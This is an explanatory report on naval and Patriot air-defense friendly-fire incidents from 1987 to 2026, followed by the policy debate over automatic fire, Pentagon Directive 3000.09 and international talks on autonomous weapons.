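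People on the aircraft carrier *Saratoga* misunderstood one another while working close together. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes how the carrier launched two Sea Sparrow missiles at the Turkish ship *Muavenet* during a NATO exercise, shortly after midnight on 2 October 1992. The missiles struck the ship's bridge 17 seconds later and killed five people, including the captain. Officers had meant to run a simulated attack, but some of the missile crew believed it was real. The Navy found that the people who carried out an order to "arm and tune" the missiles took it to mean preparing for a live shot, and that the person who gave the order had not understood this. The order closely resembles the one to bring the Patriot launchers to ready in 2003, but on the *Saratoga* several people passed the misunderstanding along through manual steps, and the launch needed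 no automatic mode.

### An automatic gun and a cloud of chaff

During the 1991 Gulf War, an automatic gun hit a friendly ship without anyone deciding to fire. On 25 February, Iraqi forces fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards the battleship *Missouri* and its escorts, and the *Missouri* released chaff to confuse the missiles. The crew of the frigate *Jarrett* had set its Phalanx gun to engage automatically, and the gun locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*, two or three miles away, but killed nobody.

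The gun could not detect that another ship lay behind its target. Automatic decoys are riskier than they seemed in the earlier discussion of ship self-defense, because a neighboring ship's automatic gun may fire at chaff as if it were an attacker. Responses that are sensible for each ship can together endanger the group.

The same attack produced one of the best-known examples of good human judgment. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, the air defense officer on the British destroyer *Gloucester*, saw a radar contact coming from the Kuwaiti coast. American A-6 attack aircraft had been flying home by much the same route, at similar speeds and often with their IFF off. Riley had less than two minutes to act. He decided the contact was a missile and ordered the ship to shoot it down. He was right, but for some time afterwards he could not explain how he had known.

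The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied the case, suggested that Riley had noticed where the contact first appeared. The missile flew lower than the jets, so the radar picked it up only when it was farther from the coast. An experienced officer might sense that difference without putting it into words, but a programmer could have written a rule for it beforehand only if somebody had recognized the pattern. The *Vincennes* crew also felt that the track in front of them behaved like an attacker. People can't tell from a feeling of recognition alone whether it comes from expertise or expectation, and Riley himself had to wait hours to find out.

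### Failing to fire

Captain Rogers had good reason to fear waiting too long. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq was at war with Iran, and its pilots regularly flew over the Gulf to attack ships trading with the Iranians. They had not attacked an American warship before, so the *Stark*'s crew had become used to the flights.

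The crew knew about the jet long before it fired. An American surveillance aircraft had reported it, the ship was tracking it, and operators called it by radio. The rules of engagement allowed the captain to defend his ship. But the Phalanx was on standby, and the crew had not readied the chaff launchers in time. Investigators estimated that the jet fired the first missile from about 20 nautical miles away. At 300 m/s, the missile would have taken roughly two minutes to reach the ship. The crew did not use that time because the people in the combat information center did not realize a missile was in the air until a lookout saw it.

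Setting the Phalanx to automatic would have improved the ship's chances, though they might still have been poor. The gun stood near the stern and the missiles came from ahead, so the captain would probably have had to turn the ship to give it a clear shot. The error also began well before any choice of mode, when the crew correctly identified the aircraft as Iraqi but wrongly assumed that this made it harmless.

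The Navy blamed the *Stark*'s captain for failing to defend his ship, and American commanders revised their guidance to stress that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Less than 14 months after the attack on the *Stark*, the *Vincennes* fired at Iran Air 655. Every captain in the Gulf knew what had happened to the *Stark*, though that alone does not explain the *Vincennes*'s decision to fire. If commanders push crews to avoid one kind of error, such as failing to fire at an attacker, some crews will make the opposite error and fire at a harmless aircraft.

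Something similar may have happened at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, on 28 January 2024. A drone that the U.S. government attributed to an Iranian-backed group struck the base, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens. Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, quote unnamed officials who said that an American drone was returning at the same time. The defenders may have confused it with the enemy drone, which was flying low and which nobody tried to shoot down.

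That account was preliminary, and other early reports suggested that the defenders had not detected the drone because it flew so low. If that is right, there was no track for anyone to make a bad decision about. Better procedures for returning drones would help prevent confusion, but only better sensors would help against a drone that the radar did not detect.

People at Tower 22 expected a friendly aircraft and may have mistaken an enemy one for it. The *Gettysburg* crew made the opposite mistake, because they thought their own aircraft had all returned and took the late arrivals for enemies. Both crews needed a reliable, current list of friendly aircraft still in the air.

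### Why the cases give no error rates

The table lists these cases alongside the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003. "Setting" describes what the weapon required a person to do, where public sources make that clear.

| Case | Who or what decided | Setting | Faulty input | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark*, 1987 | Crew did not fire | Phalanx on standby | Belief that an Iraqi jet was harmless | 37 |
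| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Captain | Human approval | Military IFF reply attached to an airliner; false reports of descent | 290 |
| *Jarrett* and *Missouri*, 1991 | Phalanx gun | Automatic | Chaff taken for a target | 0 |
| *Saratoga*, 1992 | Missile crew | Human launch | Drill taken for a real attack | 5 |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Very probably the crew | Probably semi-automatic | Aircraft classified as an anti-radiation missile | 2 |
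| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Computer, after an order to make launchers ready (disputed) | Automatic for ballistic missiles | Jet or false track classified as a ballistic missile | 1 |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Launcher's operator | Human launch | Misaligned radar, according to Iran | 176 |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Defenders did not fire | Not public | Enemy drone taken for a friendly one, or not detected | 3 |
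| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Captain | Human decision; exact setting not public | Missing friendly identification; belief that all jets had landed | 0 |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Disputed | Not public | Not public | 0 |

These cases don't show that automatic fire is safer, even though people made the decision in most of them and those cases account for most of the deaths. Two airliners account for 466 of the 514 deaths, and an airliner carries hundreds of people whoever decides to shoot at it. If the *Jarrett*'s gun had hit a crowded compartment, the automatic row would show many more deaths, even though the gun would have chosen its target no differently.

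Comparing error rates also requires knowing how long crews used each setting. The Aegis captain who spent months in the Gulf with no doctrine active added to the hours under human control, which far outnumber the hours under automatic control. Suppose crews made eight mistakes in 20,000 hours under human control and one mistake in 500 hours under automatic control (both invented). The automatic setting would then have five times as many mistakes per hour. If the 500 hours were 5,000, it would have half as many per hour, but the table would be the same.

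Mistakes per hour may be the wrong measure. Crews tend to switch on automatic fire when they expect an attack, so an hour of it contains more missiles, more friendly jets in a hurry and more jamming than an hour of peacetime patrol. Analysts could count mistakes per track or per engagement instead, but they would then have to decide whether the three losses in Kuwait were one mistake or three. The losses would count as independent only if the person or system that fired had judged each jet separately.

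The cases also reach the public unevenly, because a crashed aircraft is hard to hide and a correct decision to hold fire usually leaves nothing to report. Mistaken shots can also go almost unnoticed if they miss. Business Insider notes that in February 2024 a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea, but a technical fault kept the missiles from reaching it. Central Command's first statement about the *Gettysburg* mentioned only the jet the ship had shot down. The public learned the full story of the second and third jets from an investigation released almost a year later.

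A record free of friendly fire would not answer the question either, because few weapons have fired often enough near friendly aircraft to rule out luck. A better test would have crews judge recorded tracks without knowing the outcome, run the same tracks through stored rules, and count the friendly aircraft each would have shot and the missiles each would have let through. The *Vincennes* recordings would make a good first case, but the test crew would have to be as tired and frightened as the real one and hear the same wrong reports.

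## How has automatic fire been restricted since 2003, and has it helped?

During the 2003 war, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby after the first of the two shootdowns and took away the batteries' authority to fire after the second.

### Standby, then no authority to fire

The standby order left batteries in automatic mode, so, by Hawley's account, an instruction to get ready triggered the launch that killed Lieutenant White. After his death, the Air Force denied Patriot units any engagement authority, even to defend themselves against a missile heading straight for their own radar. Hawley writes that a battery could then fire only with specific permission from the Air Force's controlling authority.

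The new rule addressed a weakness. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little information beyond the computer's label, whereas an Air Force controller might have had independent evidence, such as tracks from an E-3 radar aircraft. But calling the controller takes time, and crews have little time to respond to a ballistic missile.

Bertuccelli put the time from detection to launch at 50 to 100 seconds, and Iraq's Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes. Suppose a missile flies for 210 seconds, the radar detects it after 60 seconds, and the interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach it (the last two figures are invented). The battery must then launch within 120 seconds of detection. If its own work takes 50 to 100 seconds, it has 20 to 70 seconds to get permission. A 45-second call would fit only if the crew finished everything else within 75 seconds. If two missiles arrived together,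 the second request might have to wait for the answer to the first.

Hawley considers the time often too short for such a rule to be practical, and says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, this did no harm, because there were no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to shoot at. If the rule had applied from the first day of the war and half the permissions had come too late (a share assumed for illustration), four or five of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged would have come in unopposed. Some might have landed in empty desert, but a single Scud killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran in 1991.

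No Patriot fired again during the invasion, so none shot down another friendly aircraft. This does not show whether the crews or the software had improved. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force kept engagement authority for every Patriot shot. By then the Army had also tried to improve the crews and the software.

### New training, familiar mistakes

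In Hawley's view, the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right. The Army added more oversight to the decisions that lead to a shot. Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to query the system for data that would confirm or contradict its classification of a track. Alpha Battery's officers had spared White's wingman by doing this.

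Hawley thought the changes did not go far enough. The Army had added most of them to an older course without making it much longer. It also kept moving operators to other jobs before they became really proficient.

Reports from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, support him. In May 2012, soldiers at White Sands Missile Range, New Mexico, began testing Post-Deployment Build 7 (PDB-7), one of the Army's major Patriot software updates. According to DOT&E's *Patriot* for fiscal year 2012, early results showed that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements". DOT&E's *Patriot* for the following year repeated the finding after the test had ended. The same had been true of the two previous builds, PDB-6 and PDB-6.5.

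Before the 2012 test, the Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy, so the result is a little unfair to the training course. But Hawley complains about this same personnel practice, and a battery could lose its best operators the same way in a war. The office had also reached the same conclusion about two earlier builds, so the loss of operators from one unit is unlikely to explain it.

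In public results, the PDB-7 software performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others. The details are classified, so people outside the program can't tell from these results whether the new software was less likely to mistake a jet for a missile.

The testing office's recommendations are more informative on that question, because they show which tests the Army had not yet done. The earliest recommendations in the table come from the office's fiscal year 2005 report, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*.

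| Recommendation | 2005 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test Patriot in joint and coalition exercises (with many types of aircraft, in the 2005 and 2013 wording) | Made | Open | Open |
| Model IFF in the simulators | Not listed | Open | No longer listed |
| Fly a test against an anti-radiation missile target | Not listed | Open | Open |
| Improve training | Not listed | Open | Open |

By 2013 the Army had satisfied 14 of the 21 recommendations that were open the year before, apparently including the one on IFF. But ten years after a battery mistook a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, the Army had still not run the flight test that the office wanted against a target imitating such a missile. The test was meant to check the models and simulations. Without it, engineers would be less sure how a real anti-radiation missile appears to Patriot, and therefore how far they could tighten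 the criteria without missing one.

Live tests mostly measured whether Patriot hit its targets. In fiscal year 2013, for example, it intercepted four short-range ballistic missiles and three cruise missiles in five flight tests. But a crew on a test range knows that a target is coming, so it gets little practice at judging whether a track is a missile at all. The office twice asked for unannounced launches within longer waiting periods. In one test in August 2012, the crews weren't supposed to know when the targets were launched, but they were mistakenly able to hear the range's communications during the launches.

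Live firings are also far too few to measure an improvement in friendly fire. Suppose better training halved the share of mistaken engagements, from 18 percent in 2003 to 9 percent. By the usual statistical standards, testers would need about 225 engagements before the change and 225 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At five or seven flight tests a year, this would take decades. Simulators could do it in weeks, which is one reason the 2005 report's first recommendation was sensible. It was for one or two more simulators that could load a Patriot battalion with realistic numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft".

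In 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred during operational tests of Patriot's software upgrades, especially when a test departed from its script and operators met something they had not seen or trained for. He gives no count, so the incidents may have become rarer since 2003. But they show that adding the old accidents to the syllabus had not solved the problem. A crew that has learned to recognize the Tornado case can still mistake another friendly aircraft for some other type of missile.

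### Better identification and better tracks

Other changes were meant to give crews better evidence. Mode 5 replaced the unreliable Mode 4. It uses newer encryption, and one version also transmits the aircraft's position. American and allied forces planned to finish switching by mid-2020.

Mode 5 helps only if the aircraft's transponder works and the reply reaches the person who needs it. The *Gettysburg*'s display did not show Mode 5 replies on the night the cruiser shot down a Navy jet. Mode 5 also cannot help an aircraft whose transponder has no power, which was the most likely fault on the Tornado.

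A more reliable IFF could make a silent aircraft less safe, because crews would take silence more seriously. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery. With the old IFF, 200 fail to answer, but the crew knows this is common and fires at only one in 200 silent tracks, so it shoots down one friendly aircraft. With the new IFF, only ten fail to answer, but if the crew now treats silence as near-proof of a missile and fires at one in five, it shoots down two. If the crew stayed as cautious as before, it would shoot down an average of 0.05. The better equipment is still worth having, but the benefit depends on crews remembering that some friendly aircraft will not answer.

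The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), approved for full production in 2023, links sensors and launchers that used to work only within their own batteries and combines the sensor data into one set of tracks. This makes it easier to match one sensor's track with another's, which nobody did with the E-3's friendly report on White's F/A-18. But a wrong label on a combined track reaches every crew that uses it, and a crew may assume several radars agreed on the label when only one produced it.

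Successful intercepts in IBCS tests show that a launcher can use another unit's radar, but not whether operators hold fire more often when the target is a friend. Machine-learning aids that classify tracks are similarly hard to judge, because a higher score on recorded data would not by itself show that a crew makes better decisions with the aid.

### Do mass attacks bring automatic fire back?

Hawley criticizes Patriot but would keep automatic modes. He writes that some situations clearly require them, above all a saturation attack by many ballistic missiles. Such an attack could overwhelm operators who handled each engagement themselves.

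Attacks of this kind were once mostly hypothetical but are now common. On 16 May 2023, Ukraine reported 18 missiles of several types in one night's attack, mostly against Kyiv, where Patriot was among the defenses. On 23 June 2025, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the defense of the base the largest single Patriot engagement in American history and said the soldiers had about two minutes to succeed or fail. President Trump put the number of missiles at 14. One operator examining them in turn during those two minutes would have had less than nine seconds for each.

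Several crews shared that work, and neither man said which mode the batteries were in. The time pressure makes it plausible, but does not prove, that they used automatic fire against ballistic missiles. An operator in semi-automatic mode can press a button very quickly if the crew has already agreed that anything coming from Iran on a ballistic path is hostile.

A clearer case comes from the Red Sea, where the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away on 30 January 2024, according to American officials. At 300 m/s, the missile would have reached the ship in little more than five seconds. That is too little time for anyone to usefully review the shot, so any human judgment must have come earlier, when someone decided to let the gun engage.

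A single drone is slow enough for a person to handle, but large numbers of them make automation attractive. Many propeller-driven drones fly at about 50 m/s. For the invented ship in the earlier time budget, with a radar horizon of 25 km, such a drone would take 500 seconds to arrive. After the same allowances for the last 5 km, the interceptor's flight and the equipment, the crew would have 380 seconds to decide, more than enough to make several radio calls. With 30 drones on the screen, the crew would have less than 13 seconds for each.

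Drones also give commanders a reason to keep people in control. A Patriot interceptor costs millions of dollars and many attack drones cost tens of thousands, so a system that automatically fired at everything matching its criteria could use up its best missiles on cheap drones. Someone has to decide which drones to leave to guns, jammers or smaller missiles. Software can apply a rule for this, but the right choice depends on what the enemy will send next.

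Heavy attacks have therefore strengthened the case for automatic fire, but public accounts seldom mention the mode, so it is unclear how widely crews have returned to it. The same attacks also put friendly aircraft in the air, as the losses from the *Gettysburg*'s strike group and over Kuwait showed. In the earlier calculation, automatic fire made few mistakes when there were many missiles and few friendly aircraft, but crews in the recent wars have had to deal with large numbers of both.

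### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's general policy on automatic weapons dates from 2012 and applies to every service. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, replaced the original version. Its central rule is that designers must allow people to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force.

The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve every shot. A captain who studies the threat, approves a doctrine statement and has an officer turn the key to green has exercised judgment over the use of force, even if the ship then picks the targets. Whether that is an appropriate level of judgment depends on the situation. A rule requiring a person to approve every launch would fail against the 900 m/s missile, which left two seconds for a decision, though a critic could call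 the directive's flexibility a loophole.

The directive names no particular air defense system, but its categories fit the engagement modes fairly well. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as Patriot does in semi-automatic mode. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. It is "operator-supervised" if operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Patriot in automatic mode, Aegis in Auto-Special and Phalanx in automatic mode all appear to fit that category. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous.

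An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, instead of choosing each target separately, which saves a great deal of time in a mass attack. A whole class of targets does not count as such a group. Approving shots at the 30 drones now crossing the coast would therefore count as selecting the targets, but approving shots at all drones that night would not. The officer would still have to be sure that none of the 30 was friendly.

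Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that select "materiel" targets (equipment, not people) to defend crewed ships, vehicles or occupied bases locally against time-critical or saturation attacks. Air defense clearly benefits from this exemption, which is reasonable because the targets are mostly missiles, the defended area is limited and delay can be fatal.

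The exemption covers only the senior review. An exempt weapon must still go through realistic testing and a legal review, and the service must certify that its operators have had suitable training. Its displays must give clear feedback on the system's status and should indicate which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. Such a display in the battalion's truck in 2003 might have helped the tactical director realize that "ready" meant the system would fire.

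The services must also watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for further testing, and this provision might have helped even more. The Army had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks and then used it in airspace crowded with coalition aircraft, which is the sort of change the provision describes. But more testing would have helped only if someone had acted on the results, and the Army had not passed earlier test results on to its crews.

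The exemption also frees air defense weapons from a check on how quickly they can be corrected. Before a reviewed weapon enters service, the three officials must verify that programmers can change it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The RAF Board of Inquiry wanted something similar for Patriot, whose missile criteria nobody had adapted to Iraq. A separate rule for systems that use AI requires tests showing that programmers can rapidly adapt the algorithms to new data, whether or not the senior review applies. An older system that uses fixed limits instead of AI could escape both requirements.

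Another problem is that the exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. A battery set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles meets the condition about materiel targets unless its computer labels a friendly jet as a missile. The directive covers that outcome, because its definition of an "unintended engagement" includes force against anyone the operators did not mean to attack. It requires designers to minimize such engagements, but defines minimizing as reducing them to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, and gives no figure for what is acceptable.

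Hawley was skeptical of such language well before the 2023 version. He wrote that air and missile defenses had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. Developers and users claimed to meet it even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The criticism also applies to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it applies less to the rules on displays, testing and training, because an inspector could check those.

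### A rewrite on a deadline

The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons systems changed little of substance. The Pentagon's own report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), said the core remained the same. Breaking Defense reported that the new version was nine pages longer and added ethical principles, a flowchart showing which weapons need review, and a working group to advise on the process. It found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

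A larger change may be under way. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the last update to January 2023.

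The deadline fell on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, or whether any new text keeps the exemption for air defense. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the definitions instead of replacing them. It warned that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which could lead to dangerous oversights when forces use the weapons. The word "autonomous" has already misled readers about the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, which supports the article's argument.

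A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary about the risks that a rapid rewrite posed to American troops and their allies. He asked what would reduce those risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgment. No one could read the revision yet, so he was warning about what it might do. Patriot's history gives some reason for concern about testing in particular, because that program left important tests undone for years even though it was not rushed.

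The pressure for speed already affects defenses against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. In the memorandum, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, and calls for legal reviews of weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The Pentagon said the memorandum does not change the rules for using the systems in operations, so it is not an order to switch them to automatic.

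Faster approval could still raise the risk of friendly fire, because officials must reuse another service's test results when commanders face the same threat. This may be sensible for a jammer, but for a weapon that fires missiles or bullets, friendly air traffic matters as much as the threat. A counter-drone gun that was safe at a remote desert post could be dangerous beside a busy helicopter base, even if both faced identical drones. The safeguard would work only if reviewers treated the extra traffic as a "material change".

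### Is air defense a model or a warning?

The American exemption reflects a view that several governments have also put forward in international talks on autonomous weapons. They cite air defense as proof that militaries can use autonomy responsibly. Ships and bases have had automatic defenses for decades. These weapons mostly shoot at missiles, guard a limited area and are supervised by a crew that can stop them. A ban that ignored these limits could leave sailors and civilians unprotected from attacks too fast for human approval.

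Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same weapons in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They studied the history of automation in air defense and several of its failures, including the Patriot incidents, Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International Airlines flight 752. They argue that decades of small technical steps have left many operators supervising decisions they can neither fully understand nor realistically challenge. Because this happened through everyday practice, without much public debate, they believe it has made weak human control seem normal and acceptable.

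They say an operator needs three things for meaningful control: an understanding of how the system picks targets and where it fails, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to question the machine's choices instead of over-trusting them. The crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three, since they did not know about the misclassification problem, had a poor picture of the airspace and had learned to trust the system. The crew very probably gave formal approval for the shot, but they had little meaningful control over it.

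The claim about norms is harder to establish. Bode and Watts looked mainly at failures, which show that human control can be nominal but not how often it is. Militaries have also tightened control as well as loosened it. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force took authority away from Patriot crews, and Hawley found similar limits still in place 14 years later. Captain Galluch kept his Aegis ship's doctrine statements off for months at a time. These restrictions would be hard to explain if militaries had simply come to accept weak control.

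Most of the restrictions changed who could permit a shot and did much less to help the operator judge a track. If the system mislabels a track, a distant commander who relies on that label has no better evidence than the operator. The test reports support Bode and Watts on this point, since training was still inadequate for complex engagements a decade after the shootdowns.

The governments' case is strongest for a gun like Phalanx, which protects one ship at close range and is unlikely to encounter friendly aircraft. It is weaker for long-range missiles in shared airspace. Crews and commanders have to maintain the conditions that make air defense seem safe, such as limited targets and effective supervision, each time they use the weapon, because those conditions are not built into it.

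The talks take place in Geneva under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that in September 2026 states agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons. As of early October, they had not decided what to do next. A review conference will take up the question on 16–20 November.

How a treaty defines and regulates autonomous weapons could matter a great deal to air defense. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors compare features such as speed and shape with a stored target profile. A Phalanx in automatic mode meets that definition, and so does an Aegis ship with Auto-Special active and the key at green. A treaty that banned every weapon meeting the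 definition would ban both, while one that set conditions for their use could permit them.

The negotiators work by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Much of the public attention is on attack drones, such as one that Russia reportedly used in July 2026 to hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing three civilians. *The New York Times*, as cited by Outlook India, reported that people directed the drone to the gas station and its software then chose the specific target. An air defense crew waits for targets to come to it, but it can also approve an attack before anyone knows exactly what the weapon will hit.
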